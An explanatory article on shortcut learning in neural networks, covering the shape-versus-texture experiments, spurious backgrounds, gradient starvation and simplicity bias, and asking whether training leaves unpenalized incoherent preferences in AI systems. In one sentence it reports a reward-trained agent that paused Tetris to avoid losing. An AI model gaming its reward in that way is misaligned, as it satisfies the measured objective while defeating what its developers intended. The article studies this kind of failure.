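# Shortcut learning and the claim that training repairs only the errors it penalizes

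## What does it mean to say that training repairs only the errors it penalizes?

Shortcut learning is a common failure of neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind most current artificial intelligence. A network learns a feature that lets it score well on its training examples but isn't the one its designers intended, and it fails when that feature becomes unreliable. A standard example is a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) that recognizes cows by the grass under them and misses a cow on a beach.

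Some people conclude more broadly from such failures that, if training removes only the errors it penalizes, conflicts among an AI system's choices will survive wherever training never penalized them. For example, a system might pick option A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the three options fits those choices, and someone who noticed them could make money from the system.

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the results of running three photographs through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on a pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Three photographs only illustrate the point, but the paper also reports a controlled test. A classifier was trained on 13,553 images from camera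 traps, the fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild, at ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabeled 19.06% of new animal pictures from those locations and 41.04% from nine other locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. Scenery therefore probably isn't the whole explanation (lighting and camera type also differ between sites). The test shows that the classifier learned a rule tied to particular places, but it doesn't isolate the feature responsible.

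### Loss, gradient descent and the training distribution

A large network has millions or billions of parameters, the numbers that determine which output it gives for each input. Training is a search for good values. It needs a score, and the usual score is a loss: a single number that is higher when the outputs are worse. Classifiers mostly use a loss called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.99 on the right answer costs about 0.01, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The training loss is the average over all N training examples:

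L(θ) = (1/N) · [ℓ(example 1) + ℓ(example 2) + … + ℓ(example N)]

Here θ is the set of all parameters and ℓ is the loss on one example. Gradient descent computes how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower L. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Some systems learn instead from a reward, a number that is higher when the behavior is better. For these, the same method moves the parameters in the direction that raises the reward.

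The sum in that formula runs only over the training examples. If no training photograph shows a cow on sand, no term in the sum depends on how the network handles cows on sand. A gradient descent step may still change the network's answer for such a photograph, because the same parameters produce every answer, but the photograph has no influence on the step.

How often each kind of input appears matters too. The training distribution is the range of inputs on which developers train a model, together with their frequencies. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 cow photographs show grass and ten show sand. The rule "grass means cow" gets the ten sand photographs wrong. Each mistake is a penalized error, meaning an error that raises the training loss (or lowers the reward) on some training example, so the rule incurs a small penalty. If the ten photographs are removed, the rule is just as inaccurate on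 beach photographs, but training no longer penalizes those errors. They appear only after a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it trained on.

### Rules that fit, and rules that survive

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures under the term "shortcuts", which it defines as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. In one example, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

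The definition is based on nested sets of decision rules. The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. Within it is the set of rules that get the training examples right. Some of these only memorize the examples, so a smaller set contains the rules that also pass a test on fresh examples from the same distribution (an "i.i.d." test, for "independent and identically distributed"). The smallest set contains the rules that still work when the distribution shifts in a way that leaves the intended answer unchanged. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails after the shift.

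Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this with a toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between position and category, so it had learned position. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training data favors shape over position. The shortcut also depended on the network's design, since a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have learned it.

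An ordinary held-out test detects memorization but not shortcuts, because the spurious cue is as reliable in the held-out examples as in the training set. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains formally that training estimates a model's error on examples from one distribution, so the objective leaves performance on any other distribution underspecified. Several models can therefore fit the data equally well but give different answers on other distributions. Distinguishing between them requires a test on a deliberately different distribution, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) classes as one kind of "stress test".

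A core feature is the property that the intended rule uses, such as the animal's shape. A spurious feature, such as the grass, goes with the right answer in training but does not determine it. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting pictures into land birds and water birds, where the background is spurious. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (water birds really are on water more often) from those that data collection creates, as when one photographer's signature appears on every picture of a water bird and on none of the others.

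A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the training distribution but fails when conditions change in ways that the intended rule would still work under. Nonsensical answers to white noise don't show that a classifier has learned a shortcut, because the intended rule has no right answer for white noise either.

### Incoherence, Dutch books and money pumps

The errors discussed so far are wrong answers, such as the tagger missing the cow on the beach. Incoherence is a different defect: a conflict among a system's own choices or probabilities, whether or not any one of them is wrong. For example, preferring A to B, B to C, or C to A may each be reasonable on its own, but holding all three preferences together is incoherent.

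Probabilities can conflict in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.51 to a statement and also 0.51 to its negation. The forecaster would find it acceptable to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false. If a bookmaker sells the forecaster both, exactly one ticket pays, so the forecaster spends $1.02 to get a dollar back. If the two probabilities were 0.45 each, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the forecaster for 90 cents and collect a dollar. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable at the forecaster's stated probabilities, that together lose the forecaster money whatever happens. The encyclopedia entry also sets out, axiom by axiom, a theorem that some Dutch book exists against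 any betting odds that violate the laws of probability. Such probabilities are called "incoherent", a term that goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

For preferences the corresponding device is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent with cyclic preferences, that leaves the agent worse off. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and their academic example is still in use. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little salary, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay has become large. In the version that opens *Money-Pump Arguments*, the candidate holds contract A and a corrupt dean charges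 $20 for each exchange:

| Trade | Candidate gives up | Candidate receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

The candidate is back where the trading began, $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

One objection is that a candidate who foresaw this whole sequence would stop after the first trade and keep C, knowing that the third trade would end in paying for A. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a different sequence of offers. The candidate holds A and may pay a small sum at once to keep it and end the dealing. Refusing brings an offer of B, refusing that brings an offer of C, and refusing everything leaves A for free. A candidate reasoning backwards sees that they would take C over A at the last offer, so the middle offer is really a choice between B and C, and they would choose B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between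 B and a slightly more expensive A. The candidate prefers A to B by more than the small sum, so they pay it even though they foresaw every offer.

An agent that can be money-pumped, though, loses money only if someone trades with it. Likewise, a Dutch book guarantees a loss only if the forecaster takes the bets, and the forecaster can decline. Training penalizes only what happens during training, so if the dean appears in no training episode, the loss that the cycle makes possible never adds to the total penalty.

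An invariance failure is a change of answer caused by a detail that should not matter, such as the order in which a question lists its options. A system that always picks the first option will choose A over B when A is listed first, and B over A when the order is reversed. Invariance failures and incoherence can overlap, but a system can also be incoherent without an invariance failure if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in every wording. The cow classifier's error is closer to an invariance failure, because its answer changes with the scenery while the cow stays the same.

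A loss that compares single answers with labels penalizes a cycle of preferences only when the cycle includes an answer marked wrong. Suppose the training data contain a choice between A and B and another between B and C, with A and B as the approved answers. A system that answers both correctly has zero error even if it prefers C to A, which completes a cycle. If the data also include the choice between A and C, with A as the approved answer, any cycle must contain at least one penalized choice. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a penalty that would apply to incoherence itself. It is computed without labels from a model's own responses to invented choice problems, and it equals zero if and only if some consistent objective could explain those responses. The penalty would not specify which objective the model should have, so the paper proposes it as an addition to other training signals.

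### The argument and its two versions

With these terms the inference from shortcuts to preferences comes out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks learn what suffices. Among the many rules that fit the training data, training finds one that scores well there, whether or not it is the intended one.
2. An error that costs nothing in training receives no direct correction, because the training loss contains no term for it.
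3. Preferences and decisions come out of the same process as perception: adjustable parameters, a loss or a reward, and a limited training distribution.
4. Therefore incoherences that training did not punish persist.

The stars and moons illustrate the first premise, as do the networks that judge objects by texture and largely ignore shape. Geirhos and colleagues describe this kind of learning as picking any feature that is enough to tell categories apart in a given dataset. The second premise follows from the formula for the training loss. As for the third, language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word of a text, and developers then usually train them further on rewards for good responses. Geirhos and colleagues already count reward-trained systems among those that take shortcuts, and mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing.

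The word "direct" obscures a step between the second premise and the conclusion. An error with no term of its own in the loss can still disappear if correcting another error happens to remove it. People who expect success at hard tasks to select for general coherence are relying on something like this. How far the argument allows for it depends on which of two versions its defenders mean.

The strict version of the claim is that training changes an error only if it penalizes that error. One clean counterexample would refute it. To look for one, an experimenter could measure two errors in a network, train it further on examples that penalize only one of them, and measure both again. If the unpenalized error has shrunk or grown, the strict version is false.

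According to the moderate version, training reliably removes an error only if that error is penalized or depends on the same internal features as errors that are. (Internal features are the intermediate quantities that a network computes from its input and uses to produce its answer, such as a measure of how much grass a picture contains.) The experiment just described would be consistent with this version if both errors came from the same feature. Evidence against it would be an error that training never penalized, that shares no features with any penalized error, and that still disappears in run after run. One example would be a model whose preference cycles over job contracts disappeared every time it was trained only on arithmetic, although the two tasks used separate features inside the network. A single run would not be enough, because the claim is about what training removes reliably.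 The experimenter would also need evidence about the features that is independent of the result. If the disappearance of an error is itself taken as proof that it shared features with a penalized one, no observation could contradict the moderate version.

Both versions use "only if", so neither implies that penalizing an error will repair it. A penalized error that remains after training, like the ten cows on sand in a thousand, is consistent with both. Both also allow an unpenalized error to remain, so that outcome can't decide between them. The informative cases are those in which an unpenalized error disappears, and their interpretation depends on what else training was correcting at the time.

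## What did the image experiments find, and which findings have held up?

The best-known evidence that networks learn whatever suffices comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), largely the same group that later defined shortcuts. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, they asked whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognize objects by shape or by texture. Ordinary photographs can't settle this, because a cat's outline and its fur both fit the label "cat". The group therefore made pictures that combined the outline of one category with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

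### Shape against texture

The experimenters started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur, while textures for manufactured things were often many copies of the object side by side. The experimenters combined the photographs and textures into 1,280 images with conflicting cues using style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They used only photographs and textures that all four networks in the test classified correctly when each was shown alone.

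The four networks dated from 2012 to 2015 and had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. Ten people looked at the same images, each for a fraction of a second, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The score is called shape bias, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes it out as

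shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

where N(shape) is the number of answers that name the outline's category and N(texture) the number that name the surface's. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The formula drops every answer that matches neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a ResNet-50 on 1,200 images from this set, and 11.7% of its answers matched the shape and 48.4% the texture. The resulting shape bias of 19.5% leaves out about 40% of the answers.

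Geirhos and colleagues then changed the training data by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and keeping its label. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the label, so a network that relies on texture makes errors that training penalizes. A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset had a shape bias of 81%.

Another comparison suggests why the ordinary network hadn't already learned this. BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 that combine evidence from small patches without information about how the patches fit together. With 9-by-9-pixel patches, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet label among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time. The same kind of BagNet, trained and tested on stylized images, scored 10.0%. Small patches are enough for much of ImageNet, and Geirhos and colleagues suggested that the networks were taking a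 "shortcut", learning little beyond textures because textures were sufficient.

### The part played by training data

Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs favor texture because their design makes shape hard to learn. They used figures in which small copies of one letter form the outline of another, such as a large H built from small S's. Networks trained to name the large letter became at least as accurate as networks trained to name the small ones. Replacing convolution with attention, which weighs parts of the image according to their content, made little difference to shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%).

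Augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each picture, did matter. The standard recipe cuts out a random piece, which can be as small as 8% of the picture, and enlarges it. Such a piece may show a dog's fur but not its outline, so the recipe makes shape a less reliable cue than texture. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues then went back to random crops and added color distortion, blur and noise, set a minimum crop size, applied the alterations more often and trained for longer. These changes raised shape bias to 62.2% without any stylized paintings.

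That gain came with a drop in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 76.6% to 71.1%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but it had already reached 30.9% when shape bias was 48.7%, so the last 13 points of shape bias did not improve it.

Part of the drop in accuracy probably arises because texture isn't always a spurious feature. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, and similar-looking breeds may differ mostly in their coats. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary network with a version altered to favor shape, retraining only the last layer of each on six small datasets. The altered version scored higher on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) and at least slightly higher on four other datasets, but much lower on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). Training a network to ignore texture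 would therefore correct one kind of error but introduce another.

Hermann and colleagues also found that the texture-preferring networks still encoded shape, but their final layers gave it little weight. They froze a trained ResNet-50 and fitted a simple classifier to the activity in one of its last layers. The classifier identified the shape in a conflicting image 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time, where guessing would give 6.25%. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to decode than texture.

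### Preference and reliance

Images whose shape and texture conflict measure which cue dominates in that conflict, not how much a network depends on either cue to recognize ordinary images. This is the central objection of Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) draws the same distinction.

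Burgert and colleagues also objected to the images. The textures carry color and pieces of shape, as when a "bottle texture" is made of bottles. The texture also fills the background, so it covers far more of the picture than the object does. And the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered people towards shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) independently supports the point about backgrounds. It tested networks on images with the conflicting texture confined to the object and the object's shape unchanged. This masking raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on stylized images had raised them on the original pictures. The scores should hardly have changed if they measured only how well a network represents shape. Some of the large increase after stylized training may therefore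 reflect a weaker response to background texture rather than a better representation of shape.

Burgert and colleagues' alternative is to remove one cue at a time and measure what accuracy remains. They took 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces while keeping edges reduced texture. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

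| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost most when local shape was broken up, and Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The result is awkward for a pure texture account. By their own measurements, shuffling 36 tiles leaves texture fully intact, so a network that used nothing else should have done nearly as well as before. (The cuts between tiles create false edges, though, and these may do some of the damage.)

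The comparison between the 28% and the 80% is weaker, because the two alterations differ in strength. On the same measurements, the shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. A stronger filter might have reduced the network's performance much more.

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, did use a harsher one, and the order reversed. They made a shape version of each picture by smoothing it heavily along its edges, and a texture version by filling 32 irregular cells with random pieces of the picture. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, classified 84.8% of the texture versions correctly but only 32.6% of the shape versions. The cells are about as large as the tiles in a 6-by-6 grid, so piece size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The two studies also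 trained their networks differently and cut and filled the pieces differently, and neither paper separates the effects of these differences.

The ranking of models has held up better. Heinert and colleagues ranked 43 classifiers by their accuracy on the two versions and compared the result with the ranking from the original conflicting images. The rank correlation, which is 100% when two rankings are identical, was 90.5%. The original test therefore puts models in much the same order as a test without conflicts, although its percentages don't measure the share of recognition that depends on shape.

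Burgert and colleagues present their 2025 result as evidence against an inherent texture bias in CNNs, but Geirhos and colleagues had already blamed ImageNet rather than the architecture. The 2025 result undermines the inference that networks mostly use texture because they favor it when it conflicts with shape. The finding that training data can reverse this preference still holds. The older networks also still differ from people, who kept 76% of their accuracy when local shape was broken up, compared with 28% for the standard ResNet-50. Recognizing a car by a fragment of wheel can also be a shortcut, if the fragment is enough for the training pictures but fails elsewhere.

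### Backgrounds and hospitals

The evidence that networks rely on backgrounds doesn't depend on how researchers separate shape from texture. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, but some of each appear in the other setting. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

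A conventionally trained ResNet-50 classified 97.3% of new pictures correctly when birds and backgrounds were mixed in the same proportions as in training, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. If a combination makes up 1.2% of the pictures, as waterbirds on land did in training, misclassifying 40% of those pictures lowers overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the spurious feature was gender. Accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

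Training penalized mistakes on the 56 waterbirds on land and removed them. The network ended with 100% accuracy on every group of training pictures, but it still made errors on new pictures from the worst group. One explanation, given in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, is that very large networks may memorize the training examples that contradict a shortcut instead of learning the relevant feature.

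When Sagawa and colleagues made memorizing harder by adding a strong penalty on large parameter values, the network no longer fit the rare cases. Its accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% on new pictures, while its average accuracy on new pictures stayed at 95.7%. Combining the same penalty with an objective that concentrates on the worst group raised the 21.3% to 84.6%. Penalizing errors on a few dozen examples can therefore fix those errors without changing the rule that produced them.

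In medical scans, the background can reveal the hospital, as it did for the pneumonia network that relied on a metal token. Such a cue can lower the loss considerably. Suppose that two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and that 40% of the scans from one and 2% from the other show pneumonia. A network that always predicts the overall rate of 21% has an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.51. A network that identifies only the hospital and predicts that hospital's rate lowers the loss to about 0.39 without using any information about the lungs. The *Navigating Shortcuts* survey also lists image quality among the irrelevant factors that models for diagnosing pneumonia and dementia have relied on.

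### What newer training has changed

The shape-bias scores of 17% to 43% come from networks that are now more than a decade old. When Burgert and colleagues broke up local shape, ResNet-50 kept 62% accuracy with a modern training recipe, up from 28% with an older one. CLIP came within about one percentage point of people when shape was disrupted and within three when texture was reduced. Newer training does not guarantee such results, though. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two compact CNNs, kept only 24% and 22% when local shape was broken up.

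The gap is wider when cues conflict. A version of CLIP had the highest shape bias on the original conflicting images among the 20 models in Heinert and colleagues' main results, at 56.4%, compared with 95.9% for people in 2018. None of the models that Burgert and colleagues tested has more than 88 million parameters, far fewer than the multimodal systems of 2026, so these figures may understate what current systems can do. The figures also cover only texture, shape and color, not whether newer models still depend on backgrounds or on the marks that hospitals leave on scans.

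Some of the improvement clearly comes from penalizing the shortcut. Stylized pictures make texture useless in training, and blur and noise make it less reliable, so a rule based on texture raises the loss. It is harder to tell how much penalizing the shortcut contributes to the improvement from the modern ResNet-50 training recipe. Burgert and colleagues think that stronger regularization (constraints that discourage a network from fitting its training examples too closely), more augmentation and longer training probably all contributed. They also caution that some augmentations resemble their tests. For example, "cutout" blanks out part of a training picture, which penalizes a rule that needs the missing part. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, cutout alone raised shape bias only from 19.5% to 21.4%, whereas tripling the length of training raised it from 55.2% to 62.2%, with the augmentations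 unchanged and no new kind of penalty added.

Broader training data is not a sufficient explanation either. CLIP learned from a varied collection of captioned pictures, which presumably included drawings and other images on which texture is a poor guide. Yet when Heinert and colleagues tested a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-101, its shape bias on conflicting images was 24.6%, not far above the 18.1% of an ordinary ResNet-101. A version built on a transformer (a design that relies on attention throughout) scored 56.4%. On pictures with the texture smoothed away, however, the ResNet version of CLIP got 60.5% right, compared with 32.6% for the ordinary network. Caption training was thus associated with much better recognition without texture, even though the ResNet version still favored texture in most conflicts. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is not a controlled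 experiment.

The clearest gain on errors that training did not penalize comes from the 2018 experiments. Geirhos and colleagues tested how well the network trained on stylized pictures handled added noise, altered contrast and several other distortions. Its training included none of these distortions, yet it outperformed the ordinary network on almost all of them, with blurring as the exception. Training had not penalized mistakes on noisy photographs, but they still became rarer, which contradicts the strict version of the claim.

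The moderate version could explain this if both kinds of error came from the same reliance on texture, but that isn't certain. Across their 43 classifiers, Heinert and colleagues found a rank correlation of 79.3% between the original shape-bias score and accuracy on distorted pictures. The correlation was 95.1% for a score that averages a model's accuracy on the shape and texture versions, relative to its accuracy on the original pictures. Resistance to distortion correlated more strongly with the ability to use either cue than with a preference for shape, so stylized training may have helped by giving the network a second cue for when the first was damaged.

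## Why does gradient descent stop at a feature that merely suffices?

When a network is trained on ordinary photographs, training usually gives most of the weight to either shape or texture, whichever is more convenient, although the network could learn to use both equally. A model with two adjustable parameters is enough to show why.

### A model with two features

Suppose that every training example belongs to one of two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and has two features. The spurious feature equals 4y and the core feature equals y. Either one identifies the class without error, and they differ only in scale. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

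score = w_s · (spurious feature) + w_c · (core feature)

A positive score means class +1. The margin m is the score times the label, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence in that answer. On every training example here, m = 4w_s + w_c. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the residual, the probability the model gives to the wrong class, is 1/(1 + e^m). Each step of gradient descent raises w_c in proportion to the residual and w_s by four times as much.

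If both weights start at zero, w_s is therefore always four times w_c. The model then multiplies the larger weight by the larger feature, so scale matters twice. The spurious feature contributes 4w_s = 16w_c to the margin, and the core feature contributes w_c.

| Total margin | From the spurious feature | From the core feature | Residual | Margin if the spurious feature reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
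| 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.27 | −0.88 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 0.18 | 0.047 | −2.65 |
| 5 | 4.71 | 0.29 | 0.0067 | −4.41 |

At a margin of 5, the residual is under 1% of its maximum of 1, so the weights hardly move any more. If the spurious feature changes sign while the core feature stays the same, the model gives the wrong class a probability of about 99%.

The core feature wasn't hard to learn. Without the spurious feature, it would supply a margin of about 2.07 after the same amount of training, seven times the 0.29 in the table. Longer training wouldn't help. The core feature supplies a margin of 5 only when the total margin reaches 85, which takes more than 10^34 times as long as reaching a total of 5. Reversing the spurious feature would then give a margin of −75, so longer training increases the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

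### Gradient starvation

Once a network classifies an example confidently by one feature, that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the other features in it receive almost no training signal. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, applying it to frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the idea for features of different strengths.

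In the formal definition, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained network's response to j:

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

Here s_i is the strength of feature i and z_j* is the response to feature j at the end of training. The paper proves that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when both occur in the same examples. The proof covers two-class classification by networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters.

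A small demonstration in the same paper doesn't depend on that approximation. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The experimenters then shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap between the groups that a straight line could fit through, and the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard forms of regularization did not restore the curved boundary.

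*Gradient Starvation* proposes penalizing large scores instead of large weights. The penalty raised accuracy on the rarest group of celebrity photographs, blond men, from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%, though the experimenters tuned four settings for the task. They also tested the penalty on handwritten digits whose color usually matched the label in training but usually didn't in the test, and test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. This second test isn't a clean case of starvation, because color was the better predictor in training. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while color predicted 80% to 90%.

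The penalty wouldn't help in the two-feature model above, where the features always occur in the same proportion. Every training example pushes the weights in the same direction, and no penalty on the score can change that. The penalty could do more in the color experiment, because color and shape sometimes disagreed. The penalized network still learned color, but it was less confident about it, so shape could outweigh color.

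Newer theory mostly supports this account. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) relates a model's reliance on a spurious feature to the amount of regularization, the strength of the correlation, and the feature's simplicity, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the feature's covariance. When a feature is a single number, this eigenvalue is its variance, which in the two-feature model is 16 for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature. According to a theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), very wide networks learn the spurious feature faster early in training if its strength, discounted for how often it disagrees with the label, exceeds that of the core feature. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the argument to transformers, predicting that grammatical features will dominate the gradient and slow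 the learning of features related to meaning.

### Simple features and complex ones

Besides scale, the shape of the boundary that a network has to learn can give a feature an advantage. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) studied this using simple and complex features, both of which predicted the label perfectly. One threshold separates the classes in the simple feature, while in the complex features the classes occupy alternating bands along a line, so that five bands require four thresholds.

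To find out which features a trained network used, the experimenters shuffled a feature's values across examples so that it carried no information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features did not affect accuracy, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. When the experimenters removed the simple feature before training, networks learned the five-band features and reached 100% accuracy, so the networks could learn the complex features but didn't learn to use them while the simple one was available.

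Another experiment is harder to explain by sufficiency alone. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. The networks got about 95% of new examples right and still made no use of the complex features. They got 98% to 99.9% of the training examples right, so they had fitted most of the cases that the simple feature mispredicted, probably by memorizing them. Penalizing the simple rule's errors did not lead the networks to the better rule.

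Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The weights on the simple feature grow large, while those on a three-band feature hardly move from their random starting values. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out that such work lacked a general definition of a feature, and gave a rigorous one for this kind of network.

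Networks may appear to prefer simple patterns partly because those patterns are frequent. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favor patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that nature or data collection makes simple patterns common. The band experiments don't rule this out, because each band contains only part of a class, while everything on one side of the simple threshold belongs to the same class.

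### Predictive features and available ones

A feature's strength, in the sense used in *Gradient Starvation*, combines how reliably the feature indicates the label with how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated these two properties in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, calling the first predictivity and the second availability.

The experimenters built each synthetic example from two hidden numbers, one for each feature. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its number has the same sign as the label. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor, placed it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two results to make the input. They kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the shortcut's predictivity and amplification separately. Because the features were correlated, even the statistically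 optimal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent, so they counted only a network's reliance beyond that level as shortcut bias.

When the features were equally predictive, networks favored the more available one. They also favored it when it was less predictive, if it was amplified enough. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85, amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, produced a clear bias, which increased with the network's depth. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

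That result differs from the two-feature model, which is also linear but relies on the larger feature 16 to 1, because the data differ. Neither feature in the 2023 experiments separates the classes perfectly, so some examples remain misclassified and keep producing a gradient. The loss then has a single lowest point, where the weights compensate for any difference in scale. In the two-feature model, countless combinations of weights classify every example correctly, and the scale of the features determines which combination gradient descent approaches. A linear model can therefore take a shortcut that classifies the training data perfectly, and deep nonlinear networks can take even an imperfect one.

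Hermann and colleagues explained the role of nonlinearity with a neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that approximates how a very wide network learns. For a linear network, they proved that amplifying a feature doesn't make the predictions more sensitive to it than to the other one. For a network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the predictions are more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

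a · μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ grows with its predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28 and a predictivity of 0.85 to 1.04, so the weaker predictor should win once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. This gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the kernel and assumes little variation within each class, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

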